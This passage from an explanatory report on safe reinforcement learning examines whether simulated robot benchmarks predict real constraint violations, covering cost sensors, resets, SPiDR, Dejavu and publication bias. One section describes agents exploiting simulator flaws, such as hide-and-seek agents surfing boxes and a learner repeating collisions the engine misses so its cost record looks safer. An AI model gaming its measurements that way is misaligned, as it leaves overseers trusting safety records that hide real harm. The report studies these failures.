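The performance advice on the same page is more worrying for safety research. It recommends cutting the contact solver's iterations to the fewest that keep the simulation stable, because accurate forces "are not so important in reinforcement learning", where researchers often add noise to the physics anyway. Inaccurate forces may be acceptable for learning to walk, but not for a task whose cost depends on how hard the robot presses.

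The page also suggests leaving out unnecessary contacts. Its example is a humanoid task that resets as soon as the robot starts to fall, so most of the body never needs to touch the floor. This setup can count falls but can't estimate how much damage they would do.

Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium on the ant's speed-limit task, using PPO-Lag with ten seeds in each. Both versions ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost near 25, but the CRAX agent reached its plateau after about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million and exceeded the cost limit by less during training. The two suites resolve contacts differently and use different PPO implementations, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. On this task, the comparison supports trusting the final scores much more than the violations recorded during learning.

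### Why optimisers find the errors

A small average error in the physics can still produce a large error in the result, because an agent tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well, including any whose score the simulator inflates. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good in reality, and each one's simulated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The behaviour with the best simulated score will look about 16% better than it is. A learning algorithm doesn't pick from a list like this, but it has the same bias towards favourable errors.

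In a well-known example retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders first learned to run away forever, so they always won. After the researchers fixed this, the seekers learned to get around the hiders' forts by surfing on top of boxes. The hiders learned to force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle.

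These agents had no cost limit, so they are evidence about optimisers in general rather than constrained learners. But a constrained learner can exploit the cost as well as the reward. If the cost depends on the engine detecting a contact, a collision that the engine misses adds nothing to it. The agent then has a reason to repeat the movement that caused the collision, and its record will look safer as a result. Watching recordings of the trained policy and rerunning it with a smaller time step or a different engine should catch many such cases.

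Simulators can also contain software errors unrelated to optimisation. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reported that several versions of Gym, the library that then supplied most of these tasks, wrongly set contact-force readings to zero when used with MuJoCo 2.0. The affected agents had no contact-force data, and their results weren't comparable with earlier ones.

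Simulated tasks often leave out delay and wear. A robot moving at 3.2 metres per second with a delay of a tenth of a second travels 32 centimetres before it responds. In contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues warn that delays and unmodelled flexibility in the robot's parts can cause uncontrolled forces. Unless an experimenter adds wear deliberately, a simulated gearbox performs the same after 500 million steps as it did at the start.

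Simulated damage also tends to be simpler than real damage. When Coursey and colleagues remove a half-cheetah's leg, its weight, sensor readings and motor all disappear at once. A real broken leg might drag along the ground, jam, or keep sending false readings. Coursey and colleagues chose abrupt changes as the harder case and acknowledge that real ones can be gradual and subtle, but a partly broken leg may well be harder to handle safely than a missing one.

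### Resets, damage and sensing

A simulated robot that has fallen over starts its next episode upright and undamaged. Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps in 2,048 parallel copies of the environment. For the humanoid's speed-limit task, this is about 87 days of walking and at least 250,000 episodes. If a person needed one minute to stand a real robot up after each episode, the resets alone would take 174 days.

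Adapting to a fault should need far less data than learning from scratch, but automatic resets still help, because the agent doesn't have to continue from where it failed. A real robot that tips over in a narrow corridor has to get up and turn around there, possibly with a damaged leg underneath it, while a simulated agent that always restarts from a standard pose never has to learn this.

Collisions in simulation don't damage the robot, which favours algorithms that learn from their mistakes. A simulated robot can hit a pillar 100 times and learn from every collision with its body intact. On hardware, the third collision might bend an arm, which would change the robot's dynamics and make some of its earlier learning wrong. P3O learned quickly in CRAX but violated the limit more than the other algorithms did on most tasks, so it may lose much of its advantage on a real machine.

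The cost signal is also better than a real one would be. At every step, Safety Gym supplies a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object as well as a combined cost. Lagrangian methods set their penalty from the measured cost, so they inherit any error in it. If a real sensor misses a fraction $q$ of unsafe steps at random, a learner that settles at a measured cost of $d$ has a true cost of

$$\frac{d}{1-q} .$$

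If the cost limit is 25 and the sensor misses half of the unsafe steps, an agent whose measured cost is at the limit has a true cost of 50. The error would probably be worse if the sensor failed mostly in dangerous situations, such as hard impacts.

The agent's view of its surroundings is similarly idealised. Real lidar measures the distance to whatever surface reflects its light. Safety Gym's default *pseudo-lidar* instead calculates its readings from the positions of objects in the simulator, with a separate sensor for each kind of object. The agent therefore receives a direct reading of where the hazards are and doesn't have to distinguish them from goals or vases. A real lidar wouldn't detect a hazard that is only a flat circle on the ground. Pseudo-lidar makes adaptation easier, because the agent always knows where the hazards are and only has to relearn how to steer.

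Agents that rely on camera images lose much of this help and perform worse. On three CRAX tasks, every method Tomilin and colleagues tested earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with the usual sensor readings, and less still with an outside camera. The agents also had more trouble staying within the cost limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even unconstrained PPO. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so this was a harsh test, but it suggests that the standard results depend heavily on convenient sensors.

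### Years of tuning on the same tasks

Researchers have used the same few tasks for years. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) even copies Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits and cost limit of 25 into another physics engine, Brax, where PPO's top speeds may be different. If hundreds of researchers keep the ideas that score best on these tasks, some of the apparent progress will be specific to the tasks.

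There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. A proper test would take methods developed on the old tasks, freeze their settings, and compare them on new tasks of similar difficulty. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues ran such a test. Agents probably don't memorise individual obstacle courses, since the layouts change every episode. However, Safety Gym has no separate set of test layouts, and random layouts don't stop researchers from tuning their algorithms to the task as a whole.

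Indirect evidence shows that such tuning could seriously harm performance. Tomilin and colleagues varied the *entropy coefficient*, which sets how much an agent is rewarded for acting less predictably. Someone who tuned FOCOPS on their Goal task would set the coefficient to zero, because return was slightly higher at zero than at the default (37.4 against 36.8). On the robot-arm task, the same choice reduced return from 112.9 at the default to 22.8. These averages come from only three seeds, but the difference on the robot-arm task is very large.

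Rankings can also change when a task moves to a new suite. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, Ji and colleagues found that FOCOPS and PPO-Lag earned almost the same return, 71% and 72% of PPO's. On the easiest version of the task in CRAX, FOCOPS earned a return of 228 and PPO-Lag earned 2,443.

Differences in implementation seem at least as likely to explain this as overfitting to the older suite. In another comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lag's return on the humanoid was 72% of PPO's in their library and 7% in OpenAI's older one.

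### The case for simulated benchmarks

Defenders of simulated benchmarks mostly accept these limitations. Ray and colleagues credit simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes, because agents can try things in them "without meaningful consequences". Researchers wouldn't let an untrained agent control a real humanoid for 87 days to find out whether its penalty rises too slowly. Shared tasks also make results comparable, and fast simulators make it practical to repeat experiments. Brax's developers, who helped to build MJX, say that it doesn't suit every rigid-body simulation but is useful for many real robotics tasks.

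Simulators are also a cheap way to find failures. If a policy keeps breaking its limit even with perfect sensors, no delay and an undamaged body, its designers have good reason to fix it before trying it on a physical robot. Some of these failures will be artefacts of the simulator, but checking whether a failure is real is usually much cheaper than repairing a robot.

Even the crude costs are defensible for comparing algorithms, because an algorithm's ability to raise reward while keeping cost below 25 doesn't depend on what the cost represents. Results from a task with hazards the agent can pass through can therefore support the claim that one constrained learner beats another on that task, if both were tuned equally and neither exploited a fault in the physics.

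Showing that a robot is safe requires much more than good results on a simulated benchmark, including a cost that tracks injury or damage and evidence that the simulator predicts what the real machine will do. Benchmark authors are generally careful not to claim that their results show this. Ray and colleagues say that their environments are inspired by practical safety issues in robotics, "though not exact simulations of" them. Ji and colleagues write that the "transferability of the results to complex real-world safety-critical applications may be limited", and they leave transferring policies from their suite to physical robots for future work.

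## Comparing simulated and real violations

Researchers have to run the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot to find out whether simulated violations predict real ones. Hardware trials are slow and can damage equipment, so these comparisons tend to cover one or two robots and a handful of policies.

### Level, ranking and bound

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which results in a simulator forecast results in the real system. For violations, this can mean that the real rate is close to the simulated one (agreement in level), that the safest method in simulation is also the safest in reality (agreement in ranking), or that the real rate is no higher than the simulated one (a bound). A simulator can have one of these properties without the others, as in these invented results for three methods:

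| Simulated violation rates | Real violation rates | Level | Ranking | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6% | 12%, 14%, 16% | wrong | right | fails |
| 10%, 12%, 14% | 3%, 2%, 1% | wrong | reversed | holds |
| 5.0%, 5.2%, 5.4% | 5.4%, 5.2%, 5.0% | nearly right | reversed | narrowly fails |

In the top row, the correlation between simulated and real rates is 1, although the real robots violate the constraint up to six times as often as predicted. That simulator would suit a researcher who only wants to pick the best method. Someone approving a robot for use near people would prefer the simulator in the middle row, and an operator budgeting for repairs would prefer the one in the bottom row.

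### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether comparisons made in it hold in reality, and less by how realistic it looks. They made a 3D scan of a laboratory containing obstacles and loaded it into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. They ran nine navigation models in the replica and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. The robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 actions.

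Their measure, the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC), treats each model as one point. If $s_i$ is the simulated score of model $i$ and $r_i$ its real score, the usual correlation formula is

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}} ,$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over all models. With the simulator settings of a public navigation contest from 2019, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18.

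Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. The agents had learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that a real robot couldn't cross, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest legal route.

After the simulator's settings were tuned to raise the correlation, the SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success rate, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. Under that score, the number of model pairs ranked differently in simulation and reality fell from 9 to 5, out of 36. A random ranking would reverse 18 pairs on average, so even the original settings did better than chance.

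These correlations are imprecise because they are based on nine points. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The 0.844 is probably also an overestimate, because Kadian and colleagues selected the settings that produced it for their high correlation. A better test would apply those settings to new models in a different room.

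The study also measured navigation rather than safety, and collisions mattered only if a trial had more than 40. But the sliding would be at least as misleading in a safety benchmark, because a simulated robot that slides past an obstacle is in contact with it only briefly, whereas a real one may hit it hard and get stuck.

### A safety rate that hid collisions

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared violations more directly. They trained a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach goals among eight cylinders. Their method limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rather than of all episodes. They then ran the policy on a different wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout.

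| Measure | Simulation | 500 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all trials | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, trials that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The safety rate is the share of recorded states, not trials, that count as safe. For each state, the software computes the range of actions the policy could output if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. It picks nine actions from that range and uses a simple model to simulate the robot's motion for one control interval under each. A state counts as safe if the robot stays clear of the obstacles in all nine simulations.

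In the real trials that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed the check, so even these trials added mostly safe states. The overall safety rate could therefore rise slightly while collisions became almost five times as common.

He and colleagues take the matching safety rates as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot. But the collision rate got worse, and it is much better evidence of how safe the robot was. They attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and motor delays. A check that looks one interval ahead with an idealised robot would miss many such problems.

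The real-world collision rate of 8% (40 of 500 trials) has a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 10.7% if the trials are independent. They may not be, because the collision rate has a reported standard deviation of 4 percentage points, presumably between five separately trained policies. Treating each policy as one observation widens the interval to between 3% and 13%. The simulated rate of 1.7% may be even less certain, because each simulated evaluation used five seeds and ten pairs of start and goal, and so may have included only a few dozen episodes.

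In simulation, an older constrained learner called RCPO had a lower average cost than the new method (1.17 against 1.52), but it also had a lower safety rate (97.4% against 99.1%) and more collisions (4.0% against 1.7%). He and colleagues argue that average cost alone is a poor guide to safety. Another 500 hardware trials with RCPO on the Jackal would have shown which simulated measure better predicts real collisions, but they published real rates only for their own method.

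The matching layout limits the result too. The trials tested a change of robot, sensors and physics, but not a change of room.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Even with domain randomisation, real costs can exceed simulated ones. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. An agent chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also has a cost. In every simulator, action 1 leads there 60% of the time and action 2 50%, while the real figures are 70% and 60%. If the cost limit allows the agent to reach that state 60% of the time, training selects action 1 for its higher reward, and the real agent exceeds the limit. Averaging over more simulators doesn't help, because they all have the same error.

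SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a safety margin where the simulators disagree. Training works as follows:

1. The policy acts in many simulators, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At every step, a further group of simulators with other parameters receives the same state and action, and each predicts the next state.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds these variances up to get $v(s,a)$.
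4. A constrained learner trains on the cost $c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, with the original limit $d$.

For example, three simulators might predict that a car will be moving at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second after braking gently, but at 1, 2 and 3 after a sharp turn. The variances are 0.01 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, braking adds 0.005 to the cost and turning adds 0.5. The policy therefore learns to turn sharply only when the reward justifies it, even if the simulated car never hits anything.

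The method's guarantee starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big] .$$

$C_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and $L$ bounds how quickly expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. If the penalty added during training is at least as large as the last term, a policy that meets the cost limit in training also meets it in reality.

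$D$ is unknown without real data, so SPiDR uses $\lambda v$ in its place. As and colleagues prove that disagreement between simulators bounds $D$ with high probability, up to some error terms. They assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones, that states stay within a bounded region, and that the simulators' predictions always differ at least slightly. One of the error terms comes from the gap between the simulators and reality, and adding more simulators doesn't shrink it. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover this gap, but nobody can confirm that it is from simulation alone.

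Yarden As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and its cost rose with the energy of an impact. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow walking commands while keeping every joint out of the outer quarter of its range. The team ran five trials with the car and ten per policy with the Go1.

On both robots, plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, since the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. The Go1 finished every trial without falling when it used SPiDR, but with a rival method, RAMU, it followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

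This is good evidence that meeting an average limit across randomised simulators isn't enough. The evidence that SPiDR is safe is weaker, because ten trials without a fall are compatible with that policy falling up to 26% of the time.

As and colleagues also used the real robots to choose $\lambda$. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured real cost is close to the limit. They point out that if the starting value is large enough, the first deployment is already safe, so the real data serve only to improve performance. That is reasonable, but with so few trials, the policy at the final, lower $\lambda$ could have a true cost somewhat above the limit. Ruling this out would require fresh trials at that value.

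Simpler remedies did worse. Lowering the simulated cost limit to 7.5, or even to zero, reduced the real car's cost but didn't bring it within the original limit. With a limit of zero, the learner couldn't meet the limit in training either. In a test between two car simulators, plain domain randomisation stayed unsafe even with a range of throttle strengths four times as wide.

### Testing a policy on another policy's data

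*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. Its method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe baseline policy already runs the real machine. A candidate policy trains in simulation, and Dejavu uses the baseline's records to estimate the candidate's real cost before the candidate controls the machine.

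It does this by applying importance sampling to actions instead of test conditions. Suppose the baseline turns left in 20% of episodes and the candidate would do so in 40%. Each recorded left turn gets a weight of $0.4/0.2 = 2$, and each other episode gets a weight of $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. If left turns have a cost of 10 and other episodes have a cost of 0, the baseline's average cost is 2 and the weighted average is 4, which would be the candidate's average cost. In longer tasks, the weight is the product of these ratios over all steps so far.

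Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost and deploys the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. The bound works like a bet that the candidate's mean cost is below the limit. If the mean is at or above the limit, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. A 20-fold gain is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe. Because the 5% figure covers the whole course of the betting, an operator can check after every batch of data and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

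A machine may go through many updates, and each one adds to the risk of a mistake, so Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among its tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the budget, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the full budget. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe. This guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no policy ever deployed has an expected discounted cost above the limit, though individual episodes can still exceed it. A bad simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it produces fewer candidates that pass, or candidates that need more real data.

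The guarantee requires independent episodes, unchanging real dynamics and weights that never exceed a cap, which was about 2.7 in the experiments. Dejavu trims any larger weight, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. On average, 80% of the total weight remained after trimming on the half-cheetah, 92% on a navigation task and 98% on a small grid world, so the assumption about the cap didn't strictly hold. If only 80% remained at every step, the half-cheetah's cost could be up to about 20 higher than estimated, on a task with a limit of 5.

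The results were much better than this worst case. Across 20 seeds, Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. Still, even if none of the 20 seeds led to an unsafe deployment, the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs would be 14%, so the experiment only weakly tests the guaranteed limit of 10%.

The "real" environment was a second simulator with different settings, such as motors 10% to 30% stronger for the half-cheetah, and no hardware was used. Each half-cheetah run took about 9.6 million steps in this second simulator, equivalent to five and a half days of continuous running. Tangri and Calliess name the need for this much data as the main limitation.

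### Failures that no simulator contains

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* has some of the most impressive hardware, but its guarantee applies only to the environment in which the agent trains. Its algorithm computes an ordinary PPO update and modifies it if it would violate the estimated cost constraint. By the paper's theorem, with high probability, the policy never exceeds its limit during training by more than the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes.

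The theorem doesn't compare the simulator with a robot. The policies rely on ordinary domain randomisation, with random pushes, friction and sensor errors, to transfer. The study reports that its experiments didn't meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including the required number of episodes.

In hardware tests, a Unitree G1 humanoid performed whole-body movements such as squatting and crawling, and a small Crazyflie drone flew to changing targets while avoiding moving obstacles. The study reports these tests as successes, with pictures and videos, but gives no number of trials or violation rate for them. Its published violation rates come from training in simulation. The hardware tests therefore show that such policies can work on real robots, but not how often they fail.

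A real hazard that is missing from every simulator can cause any method that relies on simulation to fail. Suppose a wheeled robot trains on dry floors with a wide range of friction, and the real floor has a patch of oil. The average simulated cost is low because the robot always stops in time. SPiDR adds little penalty if the simulators all predict similar stopping distances. The safety check from the Jackal study passes because its robot model does not include wheel slip. A guarantee about training still holds in the simulator even though the real robot skids. Wider randomisation helps only if the designers include oil.

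Caution can protect a robot from hazards that its designers did not model, but only if it happens to suit the hazard. SPiDR trained a car in a simulator that did not model tyre forces, then tested it in one that did. The car still met its safety limit, probably because it had learned to drive slowly. Driving slowly would also help on oil, but it would not help if the camera froze.

Dejavu is a partial exception, because oil that was on the floor while the baseline was running affects the recorded costs. It can't account for oil that someone spills later. It may also miss a patch that only the candidate would reach. Reaching that patch could require a long series of actions that are rare under the baseline, and the cap trims the weights of such episodes. None of these methods can respond to harm that the cost sensor doesn't register.

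### Why published deployments may look too safe

Reported results from real deployments are probably better than typical results. Researchers usually put a policy on an expensive robot only after it looks safe in simulation. If it then fails, they can adjust the simulator, retrain and try again, and the paper may describe only the last attempt. Transfers that never work are also harder to publish, and videos of good runs are more persuasive.

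This selection has a larger effect when each team runs few trials. Suppose 20 teams each have a policy that violates its constraint in 20% of real trials, and each team runs ten trials. Each team has about an 11% chance of seeing no violations, so about two of the 20 would see none. If only those teams publish, the published results will show no violations, even though the true rate is 20%.

There is no good estimate of how large this effect is in safe reinforcement learning. The Jackal study is an exception because it reports that its own method collided more often in reality than in simulation. Most of the real failures reported in the SPiDR study came from the comparison methods, which may have received less tuning. Researchers could reduce the problem by announcing the number of trials in advance and reporting results for every policy they run on the robot, including early attempts.

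### Testing whether rankings carry over

The navigation experiment by Kadian and colleagues is a good model for testing whether a simulator ranks safe learning methods correctly. The same methods would run in simulation and on a real robot, with the same definition of cost. An external system such as motion capture should measure the real cost, because the robot's own sensors could miss some violations.

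The test needs a fair number of methods, because a simulator that ranks at random would get the order of three methods right one time in six, but the order of five only one time in 120. The methods should also include some that are clearly unsafe, such as plain PPO, because the order of methods with almost no violations is mostly noise. Running unsafe methods requires a robot that can survive collisions, or soft obstacles and low speeds.

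Running the trials takes most of the effort. Distinguishing a real violation rate of 5% from one of 10%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 430 trials per method. Eight methods would need about 3,400 trials, or 115 hours at two minutes each. This is demanding but realistic, since He and colleagues ran 500 trials with one method. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 trials per method. Researchers should also spread the trials over several training runs of each method.

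Noise in the real results would make even a perfect simulator's ranking differ from the real one. To estimate the size of this effect, researchers could split the real trials in half and compare the rankings from each half. If the two rankings order 4 of 28 pairs differently, a simulator that also reverses 4 pairs is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

Any tuning of the simulator should use different methods from those in the final test. The experiment should also include a known fault, such as a motor limited to 80% of its normal torque, in both the simulator and the robot, because a simulator that ranks the methods correctly for a healthy robot could still rank them incorrectly for a damaged one.
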